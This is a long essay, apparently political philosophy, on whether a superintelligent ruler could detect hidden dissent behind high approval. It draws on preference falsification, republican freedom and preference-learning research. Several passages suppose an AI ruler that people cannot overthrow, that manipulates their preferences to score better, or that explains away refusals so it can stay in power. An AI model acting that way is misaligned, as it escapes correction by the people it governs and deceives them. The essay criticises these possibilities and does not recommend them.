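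Simmons's conditions for tacit consent mostly concern whether a person knows how to refuse and can do so without serious penalty. But Joan's son might be able to refuse without any penalty and still never want to, because of how the ruler had brought him up.

An obvious objection is that every upbringing forms preferences. State schools in democracies teach children that elections are a fair way to choose a government, and most grow up believing it. Parents have great power over their children and pass on their religion, their manners and often their politics. If acceptance does not count once power has helped to form it, no government can claim to be accepted, and the principle cannot distinguish a decent government from a tyranny.

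Williams acknowledged that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense. His answer, developed in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), is to ask whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A pupil at first believes Pythagoras's theorem because a teacher with authority over her says so. Discovering this gives her no reason to doubt the theorem, since she can work through the proof herself. But if her only reason for believing that her teachers deserve to be obeyed is that they told her so, she has no support for the belief once she notices this.

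The Chinese textbooks contain both kinds of material. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and Cantoni and colleagues found that students who used the new books were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. A student who thinks China is more democratic for this reason could keep her opinion after learning why the government rewrote the book, because the elections do take place, though she might want to know how freely people can stand in them. Another student may trust local officials only because he read in the book that his government respects the law. If he learned that students a year ahead of him, who used the old book, trusted officials less, he would have reason to reconsider his trust.

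The researchers didn't tell students this and then ask them again, which would have been a direct way to apply Williams's test. The students knew in general that the Communist Party writes textbooks with political aims, and the new books still persuaded some of them. But people can know that propaganda exists without suspecting that one of their own opinions came from it.

East Germans came closer to meeting the test's conditions after 1990, when the old government could no longer punish them and they could freely read criticism of it. Some changed their minds about the state, but many did not. The views that lasted are more plausibly people's own than the same views were in 1985. Still, probably few East Germans traced their opinions about sickness insurance back to their source.

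The test is also hard to apply to a ruler who is good at explaining things. Suppose the superintelligence tells Joan's son how its schools formed his opinions, and its explanation is so reasonable that he decides to keep them. The ruler has then also caused him to accept the explanation. For the test to work, he would need to hear the explanation from someone the ruler doesn't control and have the chance to argue with people who had grown up differently.

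### Persuasion by machine

AI systems can already change what people think and do. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This makes it plausible that a superintelligence could form its subjects' preferences, but the study did not test that. The AI systems did not govern the people they persuaded, teach them as children, or control what else they could read. Agreeing to give money is also a much smaller change than coming to want a particular ruler. The German evidence concerns decades of daily life under a government, and no experiment on AI persuasion has lasted nearly that long. A ruler with that much time might not need to be especially persuasive in any one conversation.

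An AI might also change preferences that it is only trying to satisfy. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that most work on making AI do what people want treats those wants as fixed, even though interacting with the AI can change them. Their argument is conceptual but draws on a large body of psychology. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. They also cite an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged only certain pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation rose overall.

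Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI partly by whether people, on reflection, endorse how their preferences have changed. This test is close to Williams's and has the same weakness if the AI also guides the reflection. A superintelligence that tried only to raise its approval rating could either repair the heating in Joan's school or teach her pupils not to mind the cold.

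## A benevolent superintelligent ruler: whether people would still hide dissent

Suppose the superintelligence repairs the heating in Joan's school and has no wish to reshape anyone's opinions. It has never punished a critic and truthfully announces that it never will. If 94% of people still say they approve, the ruler can argue that they have nothing to fear, so they must mean it. This is the strongest case for trusting what people say, but fear of punishment is only one of their reasons for preference falsification.

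### What is left when punishment stops

In Kuran's model, Joan weighs her reputation against her integrity. A ruler who stops punishing critics makes opposition less risky, but Kuran counts rewards as well as punishments in reputational utility. The superintelligence still decides who gets university places, flats and research grants. If Joan thinks it is a little more generous to people who seem to like it, she has something to gain by ticking "strongly approve". She may also see little difference between a favor and a penalty, because when there are fewer university places than applicants, a favor to another woman's son could mean that hers is rejected.

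Her answer also depends on what she expects the ruler to do, and its good intentions affect her answer only by changing that expectation. She learns little from the announcement, because a vindictive ruler would make the same one. Even if she trusts the ruler today, she may wonder how a later version of it will interpret answers it has stored for thirty years.

A dissenter's neighbors may penalize her even when the ruler does not. Kuran's model allows for this, since a party can reward people indirectly through its supporters. If the superintelligence cured a school secretary's daughter of leukemia, the secretary might stop speaking to a colleague who wanted the ruler gone. In Chapkovski and Zakharov's experiment, Russian war supporters took money from the war's opponents without any official asking them to.

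This kind of pressure could produce unanimous support on its own. Suppose the ruler threatens no one and treats critics and admirers identically, and a person loses 3 units of integrity by lying completely, as Joan did in the earlier example. Pressure from neighbors makes supporting the ruler worth 6 units more than opposing it when everyone supports it, and 6 units less when everyone opposes it, with the difference changing evenly in between. While everyone supports the ruler, nobody speaks out, because the 6 units gained by supporting it exceed the 3 lost by lying. But if private opinion is spread evenly along Kuran's line, and people come to expect more than half to oppose the ruler openly, everyone ends up opposing it. The revolutionary potential is 0.5.

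Joan might also keep quiet because she assumes that the ruler, being much cleverer than she is, has already thought of her objection. This isn't preference falsification, since she isn't seeking a reward or avoiding a penalty, but the ruler still doesn't hear the objection.

### Kind masters

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has long argued that people who depend on a master's goodwill are unfree even if the master is kind. He belongs to the republican tradition, which takes its idea of freedom from the ancient Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he gives the example of an employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they like at election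 time. The employees can speak only because he allows it. He dominates them because he has the power to interfere at will, whether or not he uses it.

By Pettit's test, people have enough protection from one another if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Joan can't do this with the superintelligence because, however kindly it has treated her, she has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

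Pettit also uses this incentive to argue against the view, associated with Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. *Freedom*, an explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), calls this the ingratiation argument. If Berlin were right, an employee could make herself freer by flattering her employer until he left her alone. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because she would still depend on her employer's goodwill and would now be working to keep it.

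*A Third Concept of Liberty*, by the historian Quentin Skinner in the London Review of Books, traces this idea through the quarrel between Charles I and the English Parliament. The king's critics complained that they held their liberties by his grace and not by right, since he claimed the power to override those liberties in an emergency. They objected to the risk that he would use this power, but they also thought that merely knowing he had it made them unfree. Joan's liberty to criticize the superintelligence is similar, since it rests on a promise that the ruler could withdraw at any time.

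Pettit's theory explains why Joan has a reason to flatter a kind ruler, but we can't use it to estimate how many people would. Pettit says that domination and deference don't always go together. People who don't know that someone has power over them won't adjust to it, and some brave people defy those they depend on. He also notes that people may defer to someone who has no power to interfere with them, because they want affection or patronage. So a ruler that gave up every power except the power to do favors would probably still have flatterers.

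Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, thinks people mainly object to ranking below someone else, which he calls subordination. As Pettit reads him, a stronger person can presumably end subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power, whereas domination lasts as long as the power does. Kolodny applies the idea only to relations between individual human beings, so even a kind superintelligent ruler may not be able to end subordination this way. He also counts gratitude for unused power as a form of submission. If Joan thanks the ruler, it can't easily tell whether she is grateful for the hospitals or for being left alone.

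### Friendly AI and its pets

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's view of freedom to a superintelligence. Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many researchers have since worked on making a superintelligence friendly, so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master if it could override our choices, just as a kind owner is still a dog's master.

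He expects people to pander to the AI to make it less likely to turn against them, much as pets work to please the people who feed them. They would try to anticipate what it wanted, as many employees do with a boss who can make their lives difficult. They would also find it harder to plan, because they would keep worrying about how it might respond.

One objection is that a truly friendly AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would be at its mercy if it could harm them whenever it changed its mind. Their freedom would be safe only if its design prevented it from wanting to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence this way, and points out that making its motives permanent would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests was slightly wrong.

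This objection weakens Sparrow's prediction about pandering more than it weakens his view of freedom. If Joan were certain that the ruler would never turn against her, she would have no fear to act on, even if Sparrow is right that she would be unfree. Her answer to the survey depends on how certain she is and what favors she hopes for, whether or not she counts as dominated.

### Could the ruler earn candor?

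The best reply to Pettit and Sparrow is that people can learn to trust a ruler. Employees do criticize managers who could fire them, if those managers have taken criticism well before. Suppose the superintelligence has spent forty years thanking its critics, correcting the mistakes they found, and admitting their children to university at the same rate as everyone else's. Joan would then have good evidence that it was safe to be honest.

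How quickly a citizen learns that criticism is safe depends on how visible a penalty would be. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that the ruler is secretly vindictive, then sees 20 acquaintances criticize it without apparent harm. If a vindictive ruler would have had a 20% chance of visibly punishing each of them, her suspicion should fall to about 0.1%. If its penalties were so subtle that she had only a 1% chance of noticing each one, her suspicion should fall only to about 8%. If a vindictive ruler would behave perfectly until it no longer needed anyone's good opinion, her suspicion should stay at 10%.

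In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) thinks that people can hold a ruler to account only if its mind is roughly comparable to theirs. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People needn't understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record, and Rost doubts that they could do this with a ruler far more capable than they are.

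The problem is less serious for candor than for most of what a government does. Joan couldn't tell whether the ruler was managing the world's money supply well, but she could see whether critics kept their jobs. She would find it harder to tell whether her son had lost his place to a better candidate or because of her last complaint. She could learn more by comparing admission rates for critics' children and everyone else's, if someone independent of the ruler compiled the figures.

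People might also be able to rely on limits to the ruler's power, which would be a firmer assurance than its record. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions that AI systems could build institutions that limited their own power over people, which might happen if some of the systems cared about human welfare and wanted to protect people from others that did not. If such an institution prevented the ruler from influencing university admissions, Joan would have much less reason to worry about the ruler's intentions. Bales raises this only in a note, and thinks domination would still be likely if the systems were indifferent to human welfare.

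The ruler also can't build a record of tolerating criticism unless people criticize it. If everyone in Joan's city keeps quiet, she can't be reassured by seeing people she knows criticize the ruler and go unpunished. The ruler might reward criticism to encourage it, but then some people would criticize it for the reward.

### Complaining for effect

Suppose thoughtful critics get invited to advise the ruler. A colleague of Joan's who thinks it governs very well might then find some faults to write about. Like Joan, he would be falsifying his preference, but he would be hiding approval. If the ruler assumed that all criticism was sincere, it would count him as an opponent.

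People can also exaggerate their discontent, and a ruler who makes concessions to opponents gives them a reason to. In Kuran's model, the government makes larger concessions as open opposition grows, by giving opponents posts or by changing policy. In 1978 the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers to satisfy the protesters.

The people in Kuran's model would not act on that reason, because each of them has almost no influence on what the government does. This assumption suits a national government better than a superintelligence, which could respond to each person separately. If Joan says her flat is intolerable, it might find her a better one within a week. Treiman's participants likewise gave up money to influence what an AI learned. Groups can do the same, for instance if all the teachers in the city agree to tick "disapprove" until the ruler raises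 their pay.

The most responsive ruler might therefore get some of the worst ratings. If it repairs the heating wherever approval drops, people will learn to understate their approval before winter, which they would have no reason to do if the ruler ignored its surveys.

Opposition can also bring admiration, so teachers who privately like the ruler might join in when their colleagues mock it. But much of the admiration for dissidents depends on the risks they take, so criticism would impress people less if everyone knew it was completely safe.

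### Which way the answers would lean

Kuran doesn't compare these two biases, but a simplified version of his equations can do so. Let *A* be the reputational advantage of supporting the ruler over opposing it, including the ruler's favors and the neighbors' reactions, and let *k* be the integrity cost of a complete lie. Assume that the cost of lying rises in proportion to how far a person leans to one side, so that someone exactly in the middle loses nothing by taking either side. People then openly oppose the ruler if their private preference, on Kuran's line from 0 to 1, is above

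½ + A / 2k

If *A* is zero, the dividing point is ½ and everyone sides with the party they prefer. Suppose that *k* is 3, as it is for Joan, and that private opinion is spread evenly along the line, so half the people lean toward the opposition.

| Advantage of supporting the ruler (A) | Share openly opposed | Who falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0% | All the opponents |
| 2 | 17% | Two thirds of the opponents |
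| 1 | 33% | One third of the opponents |
| 0 | 50% | Nobody |
| −1 | 67% | One third of the supporters |
| −3 or less | 100% | All the supporters |

Private opinion is the same in every row. A ruler who stops punishing dissent lowers *A*, but *A* may not reach zero, and it could become negative if the ruler rewards critics too generously.

Hidden dissent would be more common than exaggerated discontent if the ruler distributed scarce things at its own discretion, attached names to people's answers, and had many grateful admirers. People would also be more likely to hide dissent if they could not see how critics fared. The opposite would be true if fixed rules decided who got university places, complaints reliably brought improvements, and people's friends admired dissent.

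People could exaggerate some complaints and hide others in the same survey. If Joan complains about her flat, she can get something the ruler is willing to give. If she says the ruler should hand power back to a parliament, she probably can't, and she risks losing its goodwill. So a benevolent superintelligence might hear too many complaints about its services and too few objections to its rule. If it combined the two into one satisfaction score, the errors might partly cancel out, and the score could look accurate even though many of the answers behind it were false.

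### A ruler that cannot fall

In Kuran's model, a government's power depends on how many people publicly support it, weighted by their influence. He takes this idea from Hume. Once the opposition has more than half the weighted support, it dominates the government. But a superintelligence with automated police might not need anyone's support. Kuran didn't consider such a ruler, so what follows is an inference from his equations.

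If a ruler's power is irresistible, the opposition can't promise its supporters anything after a victory or threaten to punish those who stayed loyal, because it will never win. If the ruler is a superintelligence that controls university places and medical treatment, it can keep rewarding loyalty with them however many people desert it, and they will be just as valuable to the supporters who remain. Kuran, by contrast, assumes that supporting the government becomes less rewarding as its supporters dwindle, which helps a cascade gather speed.

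Let *f* be the reputational value of supporting the ruler, *F* the value of opposing it and *S* the share of people who openly oppose it. The integrity cost of a complete lie is N(1) − N(0). Nobody will ever oppose the ruler openly if

f(1 − S) − F(S) > N(1) − N(0)

for every value of *S* from 0 to 1. Even the ruler's fiercest opponent would then support it in public, including when she expected everyone else to oppose it. If Joan would lose 3 units by lying, a constant advantage of 4 for supporting the ruler would be enough to keep her quiet. Whether people expect 20% opposition or 100%, the actual figure is zero. Universal public support is the only equilibrium, and revolutionary potential is zero.

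The condition doesn't depend on how many people privately want the ruler gone, so the public result is the same whether everyone adores or detests the ruler. Kuran makes a similar point about his own single-equilibrium example, in which nobody publicly opposes the government though everyone may want some kind of change.

A ruler who can be overthrown may eventually discover that he mistook hidden dissent for consent, as the Shah did. Kuran cites Plato's view that revolutions happen only when dissension or defeat in war has weakened the ruling class. In Kuran's model, either event would make loyalty less rewarding and could therefore start a cascade of open dissent. But a single superintelligence that governed the whole world would have no ruling class to quarrel and no foreign enemy to defeat it, so if it wrongly believed that people consented, no cascade would reveal the mistake.

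Sparrow objects on moral grounds to a ruler that people cannot overthrow. He argues that people are free only if they can check a ruler's power when the ruler's reasons fail to convince them, and that the ultimate check is their ability to overthrow the government. Under a superintelligent ruler, they would lose both this protection and the evidence of hidden dissent that a revolution provides.

But irresistible power doesn't by itself make public support universal. If a ruler that couldn't fall gave its supporters no advantage, and everyone knew this, 90% of people might openly oppose it and it would still stay in power. Such a ruler could invite criticism without the danger the Shah faced when he relaxed repression. A benevolent superintelligence would be in a better position than any human autocrat to let people speak honestly.

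Whether people hid their dissent would still depend on what they believed would happen to critics. If everyone thinks that critics lose out, nobody criticizes the ruler, and so nobody discovers that critics would have been safe. The superintelligence could receive unanimous but insincere approval indefinitely, even if it had never done anything to frighten people. A few people who value honesty much more than Joan does might speak out anyway and come to no harm. But if Joan thinks the ruler's penalties would be too subtle to notice, seeing these critics apparently unharmed will do little to reassure her.

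## Whether a superintelligence could correct for hidden dissent

A superintelligence would presumably know Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification. It would know that frightened people say they "strongly approve", and it could adjust its 94% approval figure much as a pollster adjusts for a sample with too few young people. It might also lack the vanity and the flattering advisers that may have led Ceaușescu to believe the applause he received.

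This is a good reason to think a superintelligence wouldn't take the 94% at face value. But it couldn't work out how far to lower the figure from the approvals alone. It would also need a better model of how Joan turns her wishes into answers, access to something she keeps private, or other people to compare her with. Researchers trying to get AI systems to learn what people want have run into much the same problem. They weren't writing about rulers, so applying their results to Joan is an inference.

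### Four explanations of one obedient teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, can work very well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which Google Maps learned from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommended routes improved by 16–24%. But travelers have no reason to disguise their preferences when they choose a route, as people living under a powerful ruler might when they express support.

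Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much such methods take for granted. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Each of these combinations would lead Joan to obey the ruler and tick "strongly approve":

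| What Joan wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The ruler to stay | She does what she wants |
| A parliament | She hides her wish because she expects a penalty |
| Nothing in particular | She follows habit, whatever she wants |
| A parliament | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behavior is compatible with any wants, because one can always imagine a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person wants, as in the third row. More observation wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes an observer who can perfectly predict what the person would do in every situation.

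When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination, and find that simplicity favors the wrong ones. A program for the third row only has to describe what Joan does. The program for the fourth row is hardly longer than the one for the first, because it reverses both her wants and the way she acts on them. A realistic account of Joan would probably be much longer. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

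People nevertheless judge what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what behavior is roughly sensible, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. A superintelligence could adopt ours, and would then dismiss the fourth Joan as absurd.

A superintelligence would have more trouble with the first two rows, because both describe sensible people. A colleague who has known Joan for twenty years and shares the usual human assumptions might still not know whether she is content or afraid. The colleague would need to know what Joan thinks would happen if she ticked "disapprove".

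The ruler could easily get this wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a finding that inferences about what people want can fail catastrophically when the observer is mistaken about what options those people think they have. The superintelligence might know that ticking "disapprove" carries no penalty. If it assumed that Joan knew this too, it would mistake her tick next to "approve" for sincere approval.

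A superintelligence's model of Joan would probably be far better than the ones researchers use now, most of which assume that people do what they want apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behavior will ever be free of error, though they cite experiments in which better models led to smaller mistakes. Fear is an especially difficult source of error because it pushes nearly everyone's answers in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out over a million surveys the way random slips tend to.

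### What further evidence can settle

Watching Joan for longer may not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a 2026 paper about learning a person's preferences from a personal archive, contains a short proof of this. Suppose Joan would leave exactly the same records whether she was content or afraid. A program that answers "content" 70% of the time given those records will be right 70% of the time if she is content, but only 30% of the time if she is afraid. No program can do better than 50% in both cases, and another ten years of records that would be the same in either case would not change that. The paper says that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good reasons for ruling out one of the possibilities could, but a feared ruler lacks reliable statements.

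In practice the two Joans would probably differ in small ways. The frightened one might pause for half a second before ticking the box, and a superintelligence could notice. But to learn what the pause meant, it would need people whose real preferences it already knew.

An intervention means changing something and watching how people respond. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically when this can reveal a biased person. Their simulated people repeatedly choose between options whose success rates they don't know, as a patient might choose between two clinics, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose one clinic cures 40% of its patients, but a loyal patient mistakes half of its failures for successes. She thinks it succeeds 70% of the time, because 0.4 + (0.6 × ½) = 0.7. She will choose exactly as an unbiased patient would if the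 clinic really cured 70%, so the observer can't tell the two patients apart.

The observer can then make the clinic fail every time for a while. A clear-sighted patient will give up on it, but one with strong confirmation bias, who ignores bad news more readily the surer she is, will keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify confirmation bias but may miss other biases. A patient who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure will abandon the clinic just as a clear-sighted patient would.

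A ruler who ran this test in real hospitals would have to leave people uncured to find out why they were loyal. It might also misread the result. A frightened patient could keep returning to the failing clinic because she thought leaving would look disloyal, and the ruler would conclude that she was biased in its favor.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that a decision with an obvious answer can't show exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveler whose perfectly accurate test shows no disease, however they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveler has some symptoms and hasn't taken a test, people will disagree, and their decisions show how they weigh the two.

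Suppose Joan decides whether to talk frankly about the ruler to strangers, any of whom might be an informer. If she speaks when she puts the chance below 5% and keeps quiet otherwise, she regards being reported as 19 times as bad as missing a chance to speak honestly, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. About 370 such decisions would be enough to locate her cutoff to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, according to Laidlaw and Russell's formula, if the strangers' chances of being informers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

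The ruler would have to know what chance Joan assigned to each stranger, and that she had something critical to say. But her decisions would at least contain information about her fear. If she came to believe that the superintelligence heard every conversation, she would keep quiet with everyone. The surveillance would then have destroyed some of the evidence the ruler needed, because no number of observations could reveal where her cutoff had been.

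### Diaries, pulses and brains

Joan might write things in her diary that she would never put in a survey. If the superintelligence read the diary secretly, it could learn a lot about her real preferences, but only while she didn't suspect it was reading. Wikipedia's readers seem to have begun avoiding articles about terrorism only when they learned of the surveillance, and Joan would presumably start censoring her diary once she thought it was being read.

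The ruler would therefore have to be careful about using what it read. If it repaired the heating for everyone who had complained only in a diary, people would soon guess how it knew. It also couldn't use this evidence to show outsiders that people consented without revealing where the evidence came from.

A ruler known to watch everything can't rely on disguised questions either, because it may know enough about Joan to work out her answer. Even partial knowledge weakens her protection. In the earlier coin-toss example, Joan's yes raised the probability that she wants the ruler replaced only from 40% to 57%. If the ruler could guess the toss with 90% accuracy, and guessed that it required her to answer truthfully, her yes would raise the probability to 87%.

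Joan could worry that the ruler will make such a guess even if it never does. A curtain hides a voter from an official, but Joan can't be sure what would hide her vote from a superintelligence, which might infer it from her face as she left the booth. The better the ruler is at reading people, the harder it will be to offer them a method they trust.

Total observation might also make people more honest. If Joan thinks the ruler already knows her opinion, she can't fool it with a false answer, and lying still compromises her integrity somewhat. But her neighbors can't read her mind, so she may keep falsifying her preference in front of them. She may also want to show the ruler that she is willing to go along, as the greengrocer did with his sign. If the ruler rewarded and punished opinions directly, she would have a reason to change the opinions themselves, perhaps by avoiding thinking about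 parliament until she no longer missed it. A brain scan would then accurately record a private preference that the ruler's power had helped to produce.

Involuntary signals are harder to fake than survey answers. Joan has little control over her pulse and even less over individual neurons, so the pressure that distorts surveys would distort these signals much less. But the ruler still has to interpret them. If her heart races when somebody mentions the ruler, she may hate it or fear it, or her heart may be racing because she just ran upstairs. She may also fear the ruler and still prefer it to a parliament.

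Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what an observer could gain by looking inside a decision. Alice has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat, and her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, so they will show their cards and the winner will take the money. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. The two wants are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

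If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior. Even then, the observer would have to be right about what each variable stood for, and human brains don't have labeled variables. The superintelligence could start by learning what Joan's brain does when she prefers tea to coffee, since she has no reason to lie about that, then look for the same pattern when she thinks about the ruler. This assumes that preferring a government is enough like preferring a drink for the same pattern to appear in both.

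### Whether a feeling is a decision

Even if the superintelligence solves this problem and detects that Joan feels warmly toward it, she might still privately prefer a different government. She might be grateful for the hospitals but vote for a parliament because she thinks her son should grow up in a country that governs itself. Conversely, she might long for the old parliament but vote to keep the ruler because its medicines keep her sister alive. A ruler that inferred her preference from her feelings would be wrong in both cases.

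Joan may also not have decided yet, in which case there is no decision for the ruler to find. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) cites a study of kidney allocation in which people could become indecisive when their answers had moral implications. Joan might be similarly undecided about who should govern the world, and make up her mind only after arguing about it with her sister the night before a vote.

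A perfect simulation of Joan might predict even the argument and its outcome. But a prediction that she would say yes still isn't an act of consent, for the reason Dworkin gave about imaginary contracts. Brain readings would be more useful as evidence against the ruler's claim. If they showed that most people felt dread as they ticked "strongly approve", the ruler would have good reason to doubt that the ticks were voluntary. Calm readings would rule out that objection, but they wouldn't amount to consent.

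### Comparing Joan with other people and other times

One way to look for hidden dissent without reading minds is to compare what Joan says now with what she said and how she voted before the superintelligence took power. Her earlier support for an elected parliament shows what she wanted then, so the comparison assumes that her private preferences haven't changed since. That is a strong assumption, because many East German apprentices seem to have sincerely changed their views within a few years. Joan may also have concluded from experience that the superintelligence governs better. Her son, who was four when it took over, has no earlier political opinions to compare.

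The ruler might learn more from her old letters and messages. If they show how she wrote about a headmaster she admired and one she feared, the ruler could check which of the two her praise of the ruler more closely resembles. This assumes that she hides her feelings from a superintelligence the way she once hid them from a headmaster.

People beyond a ruler's reach can speak freely, and their writing can help software understand the people who can't, as Yang found when he trained his censorship software on uncensored Twitter posts. But these outsiders may want different things from the people who live under the ruler, as some Chinese emigrants did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A superintelligence that governed the whole world would have no outsiders to study unless it left some region to govern itself. Such a region would also give Joan somewhere to go if she wanted to refuse the superintelligence's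 rule.

Economists face a similar shortage of comparisons when a policy has been in place for a long time. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history gives little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Researchers therefore used the cars Danes bought and traded under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated lower taxes. A superintelligence could try to use the same method to estimate what people would choose without it. But the researchers could look up the tax each buyer paid. Only Joan knows what she expects to suffer for dissenting, and her fear of saying it is part of what the ruler is trying to measure.

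A more promising method compares people who depend on the ruler to different degrees. Suppose approval is 94% among parents who need a university place and a flat from the ruler, but 84% among those who need only a flat. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the need for a university place accounts for ten points of the approval. The ruler might guess that the need for a flat accounts for another ten, leaving sincere approval at 74%. But if people fear losing a flat three times as much as losing a university place, the flat could account for 30 points, and sincere approval might be only 54%.

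The groups may not be alike, because parents whose children have left school are older and may remember parliament differently. The superintelligence could address this by choosing a thousand families at random and letting an independent college decide their applications. If these families then expressed less approval than others, differences in age or upbringing would be an unlikely explanation. The gap would still be a minimum estimate of how much approval was insincere, because the families would depend on the ruler for everything else and some might not believe that the college was independent.

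This is also an intervention, but it doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work showing that observers can narrow down what people want by combining information from several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann would object that this settles nothing without the assumption that people respond sensibly to their circumstances, since a person might criticize the ruler more when she is safe merely because safety makes her perverse. That assumption seems reasonable enough for Joan. The larger obstacle is that the method works only to the extent that the ruler is willing to give up power over people.

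### Corrections that remove a refusal

Suppose the superintelligence does all of this and then holds a referendum, in which 70% vote to end its rule. It knows that people sometimes exaggerate their discontent to win concessions. If it assumes that 45% of its supporters did this and that all its opponents voted honestly, it can conclude that 55% of people want it to stay. On those assumptions, the 70% is made up of the 45% who oppose it and about 25% who support it but voted against it. The vote alone couldn't prove the assumptions wrong.

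Conitzer and colleagues raise this danger in a milder setting. They argue that developers who train AI on human judgments should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Developers might want to correct these judgments for bias. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind the biases correspond to anything real, whether correcting might discard valuable information, and whether somebody could use corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

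A ruler could make biased corrections without being cynical. Each correction could be based on something people really do, such as hiding dissent out of fear or exaggerating complaints. But a ruler that wanted to stay in power would have a motive to look harder for reasons to doubt refusals than approvals, and might not notice it was doing so.

The ruler can reduce some distortions by changing how it combines answers, without reinterpreting any of them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate something from 0 to 10, and the average decides the outcome. One person's honest rating is 3 and the others give 6, so the average is 5. If she gives 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. If the median decides, the result is 6 whether she answers 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. This wouldn't help Joan, though. She ticks "strongly approve"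 to influence how the ruler treats her family, and she has the same reason to do so however the ruler combines her answer with other people's.

A more ambitious proposal in the same paper would let a ruler do without people's answers. Developers would train a model to predict how different people would rate a chatbot's possible replies, then choose a reply by a simulated vote among the predictions. This may be sensible for a chatbot. But if a superintelligence held a referendum among its models of citizens, Joan's simulated vote would be whatever the ruler's theory of her predicted, with all the corrections built in, and Joan herself would have no chance to refuse.

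The same reasoning can justify taking control away from people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an argument that a robot trying to serve human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human. They point out that this argument has a "darker side", since such a robot would take control from the human. The robot might even gain by changing what the human wants. Suppose that leaving Joan alone would score 50 by her present wants. Manipulating her into wanting something easy to supply would score 100 by her new wants and 49.9 by her old ones. If the robot gives the new wants even a 1% chance of being her true ones, manipulation has the higher expected value, at 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 = 50.4.

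A ruler estimating people's private preferences might correct their public answers in either direction, but when it is judging consent, it has reason to correct only a yes. A yes given out of fear grants no authority, so the ruler should discount it. Someone who says no hasn't consented, whatever her reasons. She might secretly like the ruler and vote against it to impress her colleagues, and it would still lack her consent. A ruler could therefore use what it knows about people's private views to question approvals, but never to overturn refusals.

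A drawback of this rule is that people might end a good government for poor reasons, or under pressure from an angry crowd, as some Iranians seem to have felt when they marched in 1979. The superintelligence could then defend its government only by the good it did, not by claiming consent.

Someone would have to check that the ruler kept to the rule. The ruler could publish its correction method before a vote, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether the method was biased in the ruler's favor. Rost argues that under a ruler far more capable than its subjects, safeguards that normally work independently start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. By this argument, the superintelligence would not acquire authority over Joan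 even if it understood her better than she understood herself. If she complained that it had misunderstood her, it could treat the complaint as another answer to correct.
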